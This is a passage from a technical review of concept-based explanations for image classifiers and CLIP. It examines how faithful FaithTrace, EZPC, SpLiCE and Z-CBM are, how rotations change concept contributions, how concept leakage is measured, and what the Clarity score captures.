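Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the influence itself as the measure of faithfulness. The table shows how often each method's top phrase had a negative influence:

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
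| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace was almost certain to win this comparison because it selects the phrase with the highest influence, which is also what the test measures. The column for random phrases is more surprising because most of these phrases appear to count against the predicted class, even though language models wrote them to fit it. One possible reason is that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of its space, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes. Moving the features towards any phrase would then also move them out of the image region, which could lower the class score whatever the phrase means.

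A second test moves the features by larger amounts, from 1% to 32% of their length, both towards the phrase and away from it, and measures the change in the classifier's confidence, computed from the class's lead over its closest rival. For ResNet-50, the gains from moving towards the top three phrases totalled 0.032 for FaithTrace, 0.010 for TEXTER, 0.002 for random phrases and almost zero for Text-To-Concept. FaithTrace also did best on the other four classifiers and on misclassified photographs.

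FaithTrace ranks phrases using only the class's own score. As with ALE's attribute table, adding the same vector to every class vector could therefore change the ranking without changing any predictions. Ranking phrases by their effect on the class's lead in score over a rival class would be better, because it would avoid this problem and favour properties that distinguish the two classes.

### What still depends on the aligner

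Both of FaithTrace's tests move the features in directions that come from the aligner, so neither can detect an aligner that connects words to the wrong features. If the aligner in the wolf example had swapped the two entries, FaithTrace would explain the prediction with "snow", at an influence of 1.9. Moving the features in that direction would raise the wolf score, so both tests would confirm the wrong word.

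The aligner is unlikely to swap two concepts completely, but it will probably mix some of them. If furry animals often stand in snow in the training photographs, the aligner can partly predict CLIP's response to fur from the classifier's response to snow. Moayeri and colleagues also trained aligners to classify ImageNet photographs directly. These did about 5 points better on tasks related to ImageNet and 11 points worse on unrelated ones, so two reasonable aligners trained with different objectives could describe the same classifier differently.

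Yamauchi and colleagues checked a few directions by synthesising images. They moved a photograph's features a long way towards a phrase and generated an image with the resulting features. For "vibrant blue plumage", the image showed blue, feather-like shapes. This is useful evidence about the aligner, but they give only a handful of examples.

The aligner also limits what any explanation can cover. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the CLIP vectors here have 512 entries, so at least 1,536 directions in the feature space have no effect on the aligned vector. The class vector may use those directions, but FaithTrace can't assign a phrase to them. The share of the class vector that lies outside those directions would be easy to compute, and it would limit how much of a prediction the phrases could explain.

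Moayeri and colleagues suggest fitting the aligner to the classifier's weights instead of its features. If t_y is CLIP's vector for the name of class y, the aligner would have to satisfy

w_y = A′t_y

for every class. Then t_y · Ah would equal w_y · h, and matching the aligned features to class names would reproduce the original scores. For ImageNet, each column of A would have to satisfy 1,000 equations with only 512 unknowns, so an exact solution is unlikely. Even an exact one would guarantee only the class names, and "snow" could still point to the wrong feature. Checking that requires a change to the photograph itself, such as replacing the snow behind the wolf with grass and measuring both the wolf score and the aligned similarity to "snow".

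## Splitting CLIP's match score into concepts

CLIP needs no aligner because its image and text vectors already share one space. But its score for "zebra" is a single number, with no separate parts for stripes or hooves. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) splits that score into a sum over thousands of named concepts. Its method, EZPC, describes each class only by its name, as CLIP does, and uses one extra matrix to bring in the concepts.

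EZPC lowers accuracy by about one point on four of the five datasets tested. A setting, λ, controls the tradeoff between accuracy and how well the concepts keep the meaning of their names.

### One matrix for images and class names

Let v be CLIP's vector for the image and t_k its vector for the name of class k, both written as rows and scaled to length 1. EZPC multiplies both by the same matrix A, which has one column a_j per concept. The new match score is

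score(k) = (vA) · (t_k A) = Σ_j (v · a_j)(t_k · a_j)

Each term is one concept's contribution and, as in ALE, is the product of a number for the image and a number for the class. But nobody has to fill in an attribute table, because the number for the class, t_k · a_j, comes from CLIP's vector for the class name, so a new class needs only a name. The explanation lists the ten largest contributions. For one photograph of a cardinal, the list starts with "a red crest on the head" at 0.020 and "a small, sparrow-like bird" at 0.016.

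EZPC uses concepts that GPT-3 wrote for an earlier concept bottleneck model, based on each dataset's class names. ImageNet has 4,751 concepts. For most other datasets, EZPC combines the ImageNet concepts with the dataset's own.

The obvious choice for column j of A is CLIP's text vector for concept j. With A = Φ, where Φ is the matrix of these vectors, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 1.3% for the 80 seen classes and 0.0% for the 20 unseen ones. The classifier probably gave the same seen class for every photograph, which would score 1/80, or 1.25%, on the seen classes and zero on the unseen ones.

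This probably happens because CLIP's phrase vectors are very similar to one another. The average cosine between two of them is 0.69, so they share a large common part. This part dominates the sum over 4,751 terms, so the class whose name is closest to it gets the highest score regardless of what the photograph shows.

Ozdemir and colleagues therefore start from Φ and train A with two losses. The matching loss is the average squared difference between the entries of A and Φ:

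L_match = (1 / dm) Σ_i Σ_j (A_ij − Φ_ij)²

Here d is the number of entries in a CLIP vector and m is the number of concepts. The reconstruction loss compares EZPC's predictions with CLIP's over a batch of B images:

L_recon = (1 / B) Σ_i KL(EZPC's class probabilities for image i ‖ CLIP's class probabilities for image i)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. Both sets come from a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The training needs no labels, because CLIP's own scores are the target. The total is

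L = L_match + λ L_recon

A larger λ makes EZPC reproduce CLIP more closely, and a smaller one keeps the columns nearer to their phrases. CLIP itself stays unchanged.

The reconstruction loss alone has a trivial solution. If A is the identity matrix, vA equals v, EZPC's scores equal CLIP's exactly, and the "concepts" are the unnamed entries of v.

### Two methods that rebuild the image vector

Ozdemir and colleagues compare EZPC with two methods that replace the image vector with a sum of concept vectors and leave the class vectors unchanged.

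Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image's vector and the average concept vector from each concept's vector. It then approximates the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. It chooses the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on their sum, which sets most of them to zero and usually leaves 5 to 20 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because the negation of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. The rebuilt vector can replace the original in CLIP's usual comparison with class names.

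*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) starts from a far larger vocabulary of about five million noun phrases, also taken from captions. Its method, Z-CBM, first retrieves the 2,048 phrases most similar to the photograph. It then fits weights to them, much as SpLiCE does, and compares the weighted sum with the class names. The weights can be negative. For a West Highland white terrier on a sofa, the explanation included "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and "NOT maltese dog terrier". A vocabulary this large probably contains many class names or close synonyms, and a list made of those would explain little.

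Both methods produce one list of concepts per photograph, regardless of class. "Modern sofa" helps rebuild the image's vector, but it may not raise the terrier class's score. Multiplying the concept's weight by its similarity to the class name would give its contribution to that score. EZPC's contributions are already specific to a class.

One experiment gives some direct evidence that SpLiCE's concept names are accurate. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. If "glasses" had labelled some unrelated mixture of features, the loss of accuracy would probably have been less specific to glasses.

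### Accuracy on five datasets

For each dataset, Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes and held out the other 20%. "Unseen" here means held out from A's training, not from CLIP's. The held-out classes also influenced the vocabulary, because GPT-3 generated the concepts from the names of all classes. The table gives harmonic means from the generalized zero-shot test. All four methods use CLIP's ResNet-50 version.

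| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% |
| CUB | 47.4% | 46.5% | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | 53.0% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 28.2% |

EZPC stays within about a point of CLIP except on the full ImageNet, where it loses 4.9 points. The losses are similar for seen and unseen classes (4.5 and 5.4 points on ImageNet), so A doesn't work only for the classes it was trained on. A matrix trained on ImageNet-100 reached 46.1% accuracy on CUB's birds, compared with CLIP's 47.1%.

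The comparison with the two baselines is less convincing. Z-CBM's 18.9% on CUB is far below CLIP's score. But Yamaguchi and colleagues reported 51.75% on birds with another version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, which scored 51.80% on its own. On ImageNet, Z-CBM slightly outscored CLIP, 62.7% to 61.9%. SpLiCE also did much better in its original tests, which used sums of 20 to 35 concepts. It matched CLIP on one dataset and scored one, four and nine points lower on three others.

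Ozdemir and colleagues ran both baselines with their default settings, which came from experiments with ViT-B/32. A penalty that suits one network may remove too many concepts for another. At least for SpLiCE, the low scores could also partly reflect a real limitation. Bhalla and colleagues note that many animal species are hard to describe in one or two words, and that adding the class names to the vocabulary improved ImageNet accuracy considerably. Comparing the methods on ViT-B/32, with each one tuned, would show how much of EZPC's lead remains.

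EZPC's speed advantage is clearer, because it adds one matrix multiplication, while SpLiCE and Z-CBM solve a new fitting problem for every image. Ozdemir and colleagues measured 5.9 milliseconds per image for EZPC, 5.8 for CLIP, 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM. Yamaguchi and colleagues had measured only about 55 milliseconds for Z-CBM on an older processor, still far slower than EZPC.

### What λ adjusts

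These are the results on ImageNet-100 for different values of λ, with CLIP for comparison:

| λ | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.7% | 37.1% | 35.8% |
| 0.1 | 62.6% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 68.1% | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| 100 | 68.0% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| 1000 | 68.0% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| CLIP | 68.0% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

Accuracy rises steeply up to λ = 1 and levels off at CLIP's own accuracy from λ = 10. Any value from 10 to 1000 would do if accuracy were the only criterion.

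The explanations get worse over the same range. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the top concepts at λ = 1 were "a vibrant blue color", "a blue body" and "a small songbird". At λ = 100, "a whiptail lizard" contributed the most, and the list included "a radiator cap", "a corset" and "a pantograph on the roof". Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that larger values of λ bring in unrelated concepts. They use λ = 1 on most datasets and accept the slightly lower accuracy.

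The rows show the trade-off unusually clearly because they differ only in λ, with the same network, vocabulary and photographs. But the numbers cover only accuracy. The evidence on whether the concept lists are sensible is one photograph at two settings, and even the list for λ = 1 includes "a loud, cuckoo-like call", which no photograph can show. There is no example for λ = 10, where EZPC already matches CLIP. If the lists are still sensible there, EZPC can name the concepts without losing accuracy on this dataset.

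The relationship may also vary between datasets. For CUB and Places365, Ozdemir and colleagues chose λ = 5 because it gave better accuracy and better explanations than λ = 1.

### Why accuracy cannot protect the names

EZPC's score depends on A only through the product of A with its own transpose, written AA′:

(vA) · (t_k A) = v AA′ t_k′

As with word vectors, a rotation therefore changes the contributions but no score, although here the entries have names. For any rotation Q of the concept space, QQ′ is the identity matrix, so replacing A with AQ gives

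(AQ)(AQ)′ = AQQ′A′ = AA′

This holds for every photograph and every class, including classes that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose there are two concepts, "blue body" and "songbird", and A is the identity matrix. The image vector is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the class vector is t = (0.8, 0.6). Rotating both vectors 45 degrees clockwise turns them into (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14).

| | "Blue body" | "Songbird" | Score |
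|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.96 |
| After the rotation | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 | 0.14 × (−0.14) = −0.02 | 0.96 |

Before the rotation, the two concepts count equally. Afterwards, the blue body accounts for the whole score and being a songbird counts slightly against the class. Both rows have the same photograph and prediction, and both sums are exact.

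The rotation doesn't change the reconstruction loss, because that loss is computed only from scores. Of the two losses, only the matching loss differs between these splits.

EZPC also rescales every column of A to length 1 after each pass through the training data. This rules out some rotations but not enough of them. In the example, both columns still have length 1 after the rotation. Cosine similarity has a related problem. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that for some models one can stretch or shrink the entries of the learned vectors without changing any prediction, which makes the cosines between them arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that fixing the vectors' lengths removes this freedom. That works for stretching but doesn't rule out rotations, which change neither lengths nor cosines.

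Experiments on ordinary networks had shown the same effect years earlier. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated a layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation. The network's predictions didn't change, but the number of different concepts that single neurons detected fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) instead trained the later layers from scratch on each version of the features. They reached 51.9% accuracy without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

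The rotation argument explains why accuracy stays level while the explanations get worse, but it doesn't by itself explain why the columns move. They have to move because the original phrase vectors barely classify. With enough training, even a very weak matching loss would lead to the matrix closest to the phrases among all those that reproduce CLIP equally well. But training stops after 10,000 steps, and with λ at 100 the matching loss has little influence on each step, so the columns may not reach that matrix before then.

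### How far the columns have moved

Even with the matching loss, the trained columns end up far from their original phrase vectors. In the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, the average cosine between the two is 0.65, an angle of about 49 degrees, which is more than the 45 degrees in the example. Ozdemir and colleagues take 0.65 as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning.

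This is doubtful, because the average cosine similarity between two different phrases is 0.69. A trained column is therefore less similar to its own phrase than two phrases typically are to each other. This might be harmless if training mainly replaced the part that all phrases share, because each column could still hold what is specific to its concept. One could test this by checking whether the column for "a blue body" is still closer to that phrase than to the other 4,750.

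Some columns kept a related meaning. When Ozdemir and colleagues retrieved the nine photographs that best matched "a red background", all had prominent red areas. For "large wings" they got birds, though that doesn't show whether the column matches wings or birds in general.

They also mapped two concepts over all of CUB's indigo buntings. The map for "a blue-gray body" peaked inside the bird's outline in 96.7% of photographs, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This test covers one species and two hand-picked concepts. Mapping "a yellow body" on the same birds would be more informative, because it would show whether the column responds to the colour or just to a bird's body.

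### Faithful to EZPC or to CLIP

Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations "faithful to the model's decision process by construction", because the contributions add up to the score that decides the prediction. This is true of EZPC as a classifier, since it computes its score by adding up exactly these contributions. But the paper's title presents them as explanations of CLIP's predictions, and CLIP doesn't compute this sum.

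The explanation can apply to CLIP only where the two classifiers agree, which happens less often than their accuracies suggest:

| Dataset | Difference in harmonic mean | Same prediction as CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 1.1 points | 92.9% |
| CUB | 0.9 points | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 points | 80.3% |
| Places365 | 1.0 points | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | 4.9 points | 72.4% |

On CIFAR-100, EZPC and CLIP are almost equally accurate but disagree on one photograph in five, because each is right on some photographs that the other gets wrong. When they disagree, EZPC's explanation applies to its own choice of class rather than CLIP's.

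The reported KL values look much better, at about 0.000006 on ImageNet-100, but they are weak evidence that the predictions match if Ozdemir and colleagues measured KL with the softmax in EZPC's loss. That softmax leaves out the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities, so all 100 classes get a probability close to 1%. Swapping two classes whose scores differ by 0.02 would then change the KL by only 0.000004, even if they were the top two.

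Perfect agreement wouldn't be enough either, because both rows in the rotation example reproduce the score of 0.96 exactly but give different reasons for it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. EZPC's contributions do depend on that choice, although its total score doesn't.

In the supplement, Ozdemir and colleagues also report a test they describe as causal. When they removed the ten largest contributions from EZPC's score for 5,000 photographs, the prediction changed in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random contributions. They take this difference as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts to make its predictions.

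However, the test never involves CLIP's own calculation. It subtracts the largest terms from a sum, which is guaranteed to make the sum smaller. The test would succeed just as well if a rotation had made the columns meaningless. In the two-concept example, removing the largest contribution lowers the score by 0.48 before the rotation and by 0.98 after it.

Every part of EZPC's score has a name, but the ten concepts shown to the reader account for little of the decision. In 83% of cases, EZPC makes the same prediction when all ten are removed. On average, 490 concepts contribute more than 0.01 each, for a total of at least 4.9. The top ten together contribute 0.23, less than 5% of that total. The average is high because some photographs have thousands of active concepts, but at the median of 190, the share would still be only about 12%.

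### Concepts that are not in the picture

For a photograph of the sea, EZPC's largest contributions came from "a beach" and "reefs", followed by "a hammock". "A paddleboard" was also in the top ten. Ozdemir and colleagues point out that the photograph contains neither a hammock nor a paddleboard, and that such concepts reflect associations with the class.

This can happen because each concept's contribution is its match with the class name multiplied by its match with the photograph. Suppose the class name "sea" matches "a hammock" at 0.25 and "white foam" at 0.10, while the photograph matches them at 0.10 and 0.20. The hammock then contributes 0.025 and the foam 0.020, so the hammock ranks higher even though the photograph matches foam twice as well. Showing the two factors separately would let readers see which concepts rank high mainly because they match the class name.

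"A hammock" may still be a faithful reason, because it raised EZPC's score for "sea", even though it doesn't describe the photograph. DCLIP's descriptors had the same problem, but EZPC's list changes with each photograph, so readers may be more likely to assume it describes what the photograph shows.

Other entries make less sense. The list for a common tern includes "caribou" and "a bait cup", and the list for cardinals in general includes "a pack of dholes", which are Asian wild dogs. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that the cause is noise in CLIP's vectors or gaps in the vocabulary. Training may also have changed the column named "caribou" so that it no longer represents caribou.

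A product can also be positive because both of its factors are negative. This is hard to avoid when there are more concepts than entries in CLIP's vectors. Suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional space, with columns of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With the same v and t as before, the contributions are 0.48, 0.05 and 0.91. They add up to 1.44, which is 1.5 times CLIP's score. This factor is the same for every image and class, so the predictions are the same as CLIP's. The third concept appears to be the main reason for the score, even though it fits neither the image, which matches it at −0.99, nor the class name, which matches it at −0.92. SpLiCE avoids this by allowing only positive weights. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report how often it happens in EZPC.

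The vocabulary has to be large for EZPC to reproduce CLIP well. The vectors of CLIP's ResNet-50 version have 1,024 entries, so a matrix with 250 concepts ignores at least 774 directions. The table shows results on ImageNet-100 for random subsets of the vocabulary:

| Concepts | Same prediction as CLIP | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69.1% | 55.8% |
| 500 | 81.0% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 67.2% |
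| 2,000 | 91.7% | 68.0% |
| 3,000 | 92.6% | 68.2% |
| 4,751 | 92.9% | 68.2% |

Most of the improvement comes before the vocabulary reaches 1,000 concepts, roughly the number of entries in each of CLIP's vectors. One would expect this if the concepts mainly served to cover the space of those vectors, whatever their names. Nobody seems to have trained EZPC on nonsense phrases, but such phrases could easily do almost as well as real concepts, as they did for Yan and colleagues.

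With 4,751 columns in 1,024 dimensions, many concepts must also overlap. The ten reasons for a wardrobe include "wood", "a piece of wood", "a solid, wooden construction" and "a wood or glass construction", each contributing about 0.03. A reader could count these as four reasons or as one reason contributing about 0.12. With fewer synonyms in the vocabulary, wood would have made up a different share of the list.

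## Measuring what explanation costs in accuracy

Most of the methods so far lost some accuracy when they restricted a classifier to named properties, though a few seemed to lose none. A short argument shows that some loss is unavoidable on the training photographs, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true on new ones. The loss is also hard to measure, because a classifier's concept scores can carry hidden information beyond the properties they are named for, which can keep its accuracy from falling.

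### The argument for an unavoidable cost

An ordinary last layer can use any class vector w_y. With a fixed attribute table, ALE can use only vectors of the form Wφ(y). The ordinary layer could use those vectors too, so the restricted classifiers are a small family R inside a larger family U. If L(f) is the error of classifier f on the training photographs, then

min over U of L(f) ≤ min over R of L(f)

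because the best classifier in R is also a candidate in U. The same holds for a concept bottleneck model, since f(g(x)) is one of the many ways to compute a class from an image.

The two sides can be equal, so the argument allows for no loss of accuracy. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without using images. They trained the final step of a concept bottleneck model on the true concept labels, so any remaining error came from the list of concepts or from the final step. With the full list, accuracy was 100% on CUB and 99.9% on HAM10K, a collection of skin lesions. After they removed a large share of the concepts, it fell to 83.6% and 84.0%. The perfect score on CUB is probably due to the cleaned labels, which give every bird of a species the same concepts and so effectively identify the species.

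A classifier can lose accuracy even when its list of concepts is complete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a class whose members have exactly one of two properties. No weighted sum of the two can pick out that class, so a linear final layer fails even with perfect concept labels. On three artificial datasets where the class depended non-linearly on the concepts, Parisini and colleagues found that a linear layer reached 69% to 86% accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy can therefore come from requiring the concepts' contributions to be summed, rather than from using named concepts.

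### New photographs and unseen classes

The inequality applies to training photographs, but a restricted classifier can do better on new ones. Suppose the training set has three zebras on dry grass and three horses in stables, and glare hides one zebra's stripes. An unrestricted classifier can get all six right by looking for grass, while a classifier limited to stripes gets five right. If the new photographs show zebras in zoo enclosures and horses in fields, the grass classifier will be wrong nearly every time, and the stripe classifier will be wrong only when a zebra's stripes are hidden.

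This advantage should shrink with more, and more varied, training photographs, because an unrestricted classifier can then learn that grass is an unreliable cue. Real examples of higher accuracy under a concept limit are hard to find. When ALE had training photographs of every class, its attribute vectors did about as well as separate classifiers on AWA and five points worse on CUB.

For an unseen class, there may be no unrestricted classifier to compare with. The larger family of classifiers still contains a vector that would recognize zebras very well, but training cannot find it without photographs of zebras. Any accuracy lost by using named attributes then has to be measured against another class embedding. Attributes outperformed word vectors in that comparison, so it showed no loss.

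### A beak score that contains the species

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has a single concept, "long beak", and has to recognise four equally common birds. Two have long beaks and two have short ones, so a truthful yes-or-no answer can identify the right bird at most half the time. But the model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training can give each species its own value:

| Bird | True label | Model's score | Prediction | Prediction after entering the true label |
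|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1 | 0.9 | Heron | Heron |
| Kingfisher | 1 | 0.7 | Kingfisher | Heron |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0.3 | Sparrow | Finch |
| Finch | 0 | 0.1 | Finch | Finch |

The final layer picks the bird whose usual score a is closest to the actual score s. A linear layer can do this by giving each bird the class score 2as − a².

Every beak score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Class accuracy is also 100%. But the explanation "kingfisher, because of its beak" is false. The model may have recognised the kingfisher by its blue feathers and encoded that in the beak score of 0.7. This is called leakage, and it lets a model with too few concepts match an unrestricted one, even though the restriction should have lowered its accuracy.

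A method can therefore have high accuracy and still lose something by explaining its predictions. Random words matched the accuracy of GPT-3's descriptors, and EZPC reached CLIP's accuracy at settings where it gave "corset" as one of its reasons for classifying an image as a bunting. In the table, leakage is visible only when a person enters the true label. The model then classifies kingfishers as herons and sparrows as finches, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

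### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the average number of bits needed to identify the class, and the mutual information I(c, y) is the number of bits that c reveals about it. If c_i is the true label of concept i and ĉ_i is the model's score, the concepts-task leakage for that concept is

CTL_i = max{0, I(ĉ_i, y) / H(y) − I(c_i, y) / H(y)}

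Identifying one of four birds takes 2 bits. The true beak label provides 1 of those bits and the model's score provides both, so the leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts. A similar measure, interconcept leakage, tests whether the scores predict one another better than the true labels do.

They also compared pairs of models with almost the same accuracy. The last column below shows how many points lower the model's final layer scores, when given the true concept labels, than a final layer trained on those labels.

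| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Loss with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | Less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | More leaky | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |
| dSprites | Less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | More leaky | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| TabularToy | Less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | More leaky | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |

On 3dshapes, both models score perfectly on the usual measures, but the leaky one loses two thirds of its accuracy when its concept scores are replaced with the true values. The models were trained the same way, except that the leaky one was trained with a tenth as much weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

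Both leakage scores were higher for the leakier model in each pair. They stayed near zero for models that pass only yes-or-no concept values to a separately trained final layer, which prevents leakage. Across eight settings, the correlation between CTL and the loss with true labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On CUB it was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for an older measure.

That loss is an imperfect standard to test against. In the four-bird example, it is zero because the model's final layer gets 50% accuracy with true labels, and a layer trained on those labels can't do better. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a large loss proves leakage but a small one doesn't rule it out.

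CTL also depends on which labels are treated as true. With CUB's cleaned labels, it detects no leakage in a model that recognises the species and infers the colour of hidden legs from it.

Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model that Parisini and colleagues compared. Using a linear final layer for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. The same two conditions lower accuracy when the concept labels are true, so a shortage of concepts can lead either to lower accuracy or to scores that represent the concepts less faithfully. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a whole vector, are an extreme case. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which these models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB with up to 90% of their concepts removed.

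### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single score that drops when a model buys accuracy with wrong concepts. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy A, sparsity S and precision P:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

Sparsity is the share of concepts that the model leaves out of a prediction. Precision is the share of the concepts it uses that annotators marked as present in the photograph. As in the generalized zero-shot test, one low value keeps the Clarity score low. For example, a model with accuracy 0.9, sparsity 0.95 and precision 0.1 gets a Clarity of only 0.25.

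They tested the measure on CUB, with all 312 attributes, and on SUN, with 102. Both have annotations for individual photographs, so a model gets no credit for naming the colour of a bird's legs when they are hidden. All the models start from CLIP's image vector. Some use CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name as the concept score. Others compute concept scores with a linear layer trained on the annotations, called the attribute predictor below.

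Each model then uses a matrix to turn the photograph's image vector into one switch per concept, and only concepts that are switched on count towards the class scores. The models differ in how training keeps most switches off. The ℓ1 version penalises the sum of the switch values, the ℓ0 version penalises the expected number of active switches, and the Bernoulli version treats each switch as random, with a very low probability of being on. These are the results on CUB with the larger of two CLIP networks. The number of concepts used is calculated from the reported sparsity.

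| Concept scores from | Switches | Accuracy | Concepts used | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Attribute predictor | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Attribute predictor | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Attribute predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

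The most accurate model has the least correct explanations. The two Bernoulli models are about equally accurate, but one gives correct reasons 54% of the time and the other 18%. Picking attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%, the share of attributes present in a typical CUB photograph.

Better concepts didn't lower accuracy in that comparison, but they did on SUN. There, the Bernoulli model had 34.5% precision and 56.4% accuracy with the attribute predictor, and 13.1% precision and 62.0% accuracy with CLIP's scores. The attribute predictor also needs annotated photographs, which the CLIP version doesn't.

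Panousis and Marcos trace this trade-off between class accuracy and correct attributes back to ALE. They also ran three published kinds of concept bottleneck model with CUB's attributes as the vocabulary. The models' precision was between 10% and 17%, so the lowest was close to that of random picks. They note that these models were designed for much larger vocabularies, so the test may be somewhat unfair.

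### What the switches may be doing

Another experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by making explanations shorter and more correct. It uses a concept bottleneck model that has no learned switches and instead ignores every concept that scores below a threshold. Panousis and Marcos retrained the final layer for each threshold.

| Threshold | Concepts used | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
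| 0.01 | 162 | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 35.2% | 79.3% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 52.4% | 72.4% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 65.3% | 61.7% | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 76.7% | 46.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 87.8% | 15.4% | 0.26 |

Reducing the number of concepts from 162 to 75 lowers accuracy by less than two points, while reducing it from 75 to 20 lowers accuracy by almost 18. At 20 concepts, about a third of the reasons are still wrong according to the annotators, though some may count as wrong only because the annotators left them out.

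The model with learned Bernoulli switches seems to avoid this trade-off. It uses about as many concepts as the model with a threshold of 0.7, but its accuracy is 31 points higher and its precision 23 points lower. One likely reason is that the switches themselves carry information about the class. The model sets them from CLIP's full image vector and learns to do so using only the class labels, so the pattern of active switches could identify a species whatever the concepts are called.

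The models that use CLIP's scores support this suspicion. Keeping the 32 highest-scoring concepts for each photograph gave 43.2% accuracy and 17.1% precision, while using learned switches gave 76.4% accuracy and 18.2% precision with 14 concepts. The switches kept fewer concepts with hardly better precision, so most of the extra accuracy must have come from something other than whether the concepts correctly described the photograph. Feeding only the switch pattern to a classifier would test this directly.

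Clarity captures only part of the problem. The model with learned switches scores 0.72 and the model with a threshold of 0.7 scores 0.58, although the second gives correct reasons more often. Because accuracy is part of the score, a model can make up for less correct concepts by classifying better, so the three components are more informative than the total. Sparsity also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Using ten concepts out of 312 gives a sparsity of 0.968, and adding a thousand concepts that the model never uses would raise this to 0.992 without changing any explanation.

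Precision also differs from faithfulness, because it counts a concept as correct if the photograph shows it, whatever produced the concept's score.

### Clarity and human trust

Panousis and Marcos asked 50 people to judge whether a model had classified a photograph correctly, based on the photograph's active concepts and their contributions. Each person rated 30 cases from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"), and a model's average rating was its trust score. Trust had a correlation of 0.975 with clarity and 0.940 with precision. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

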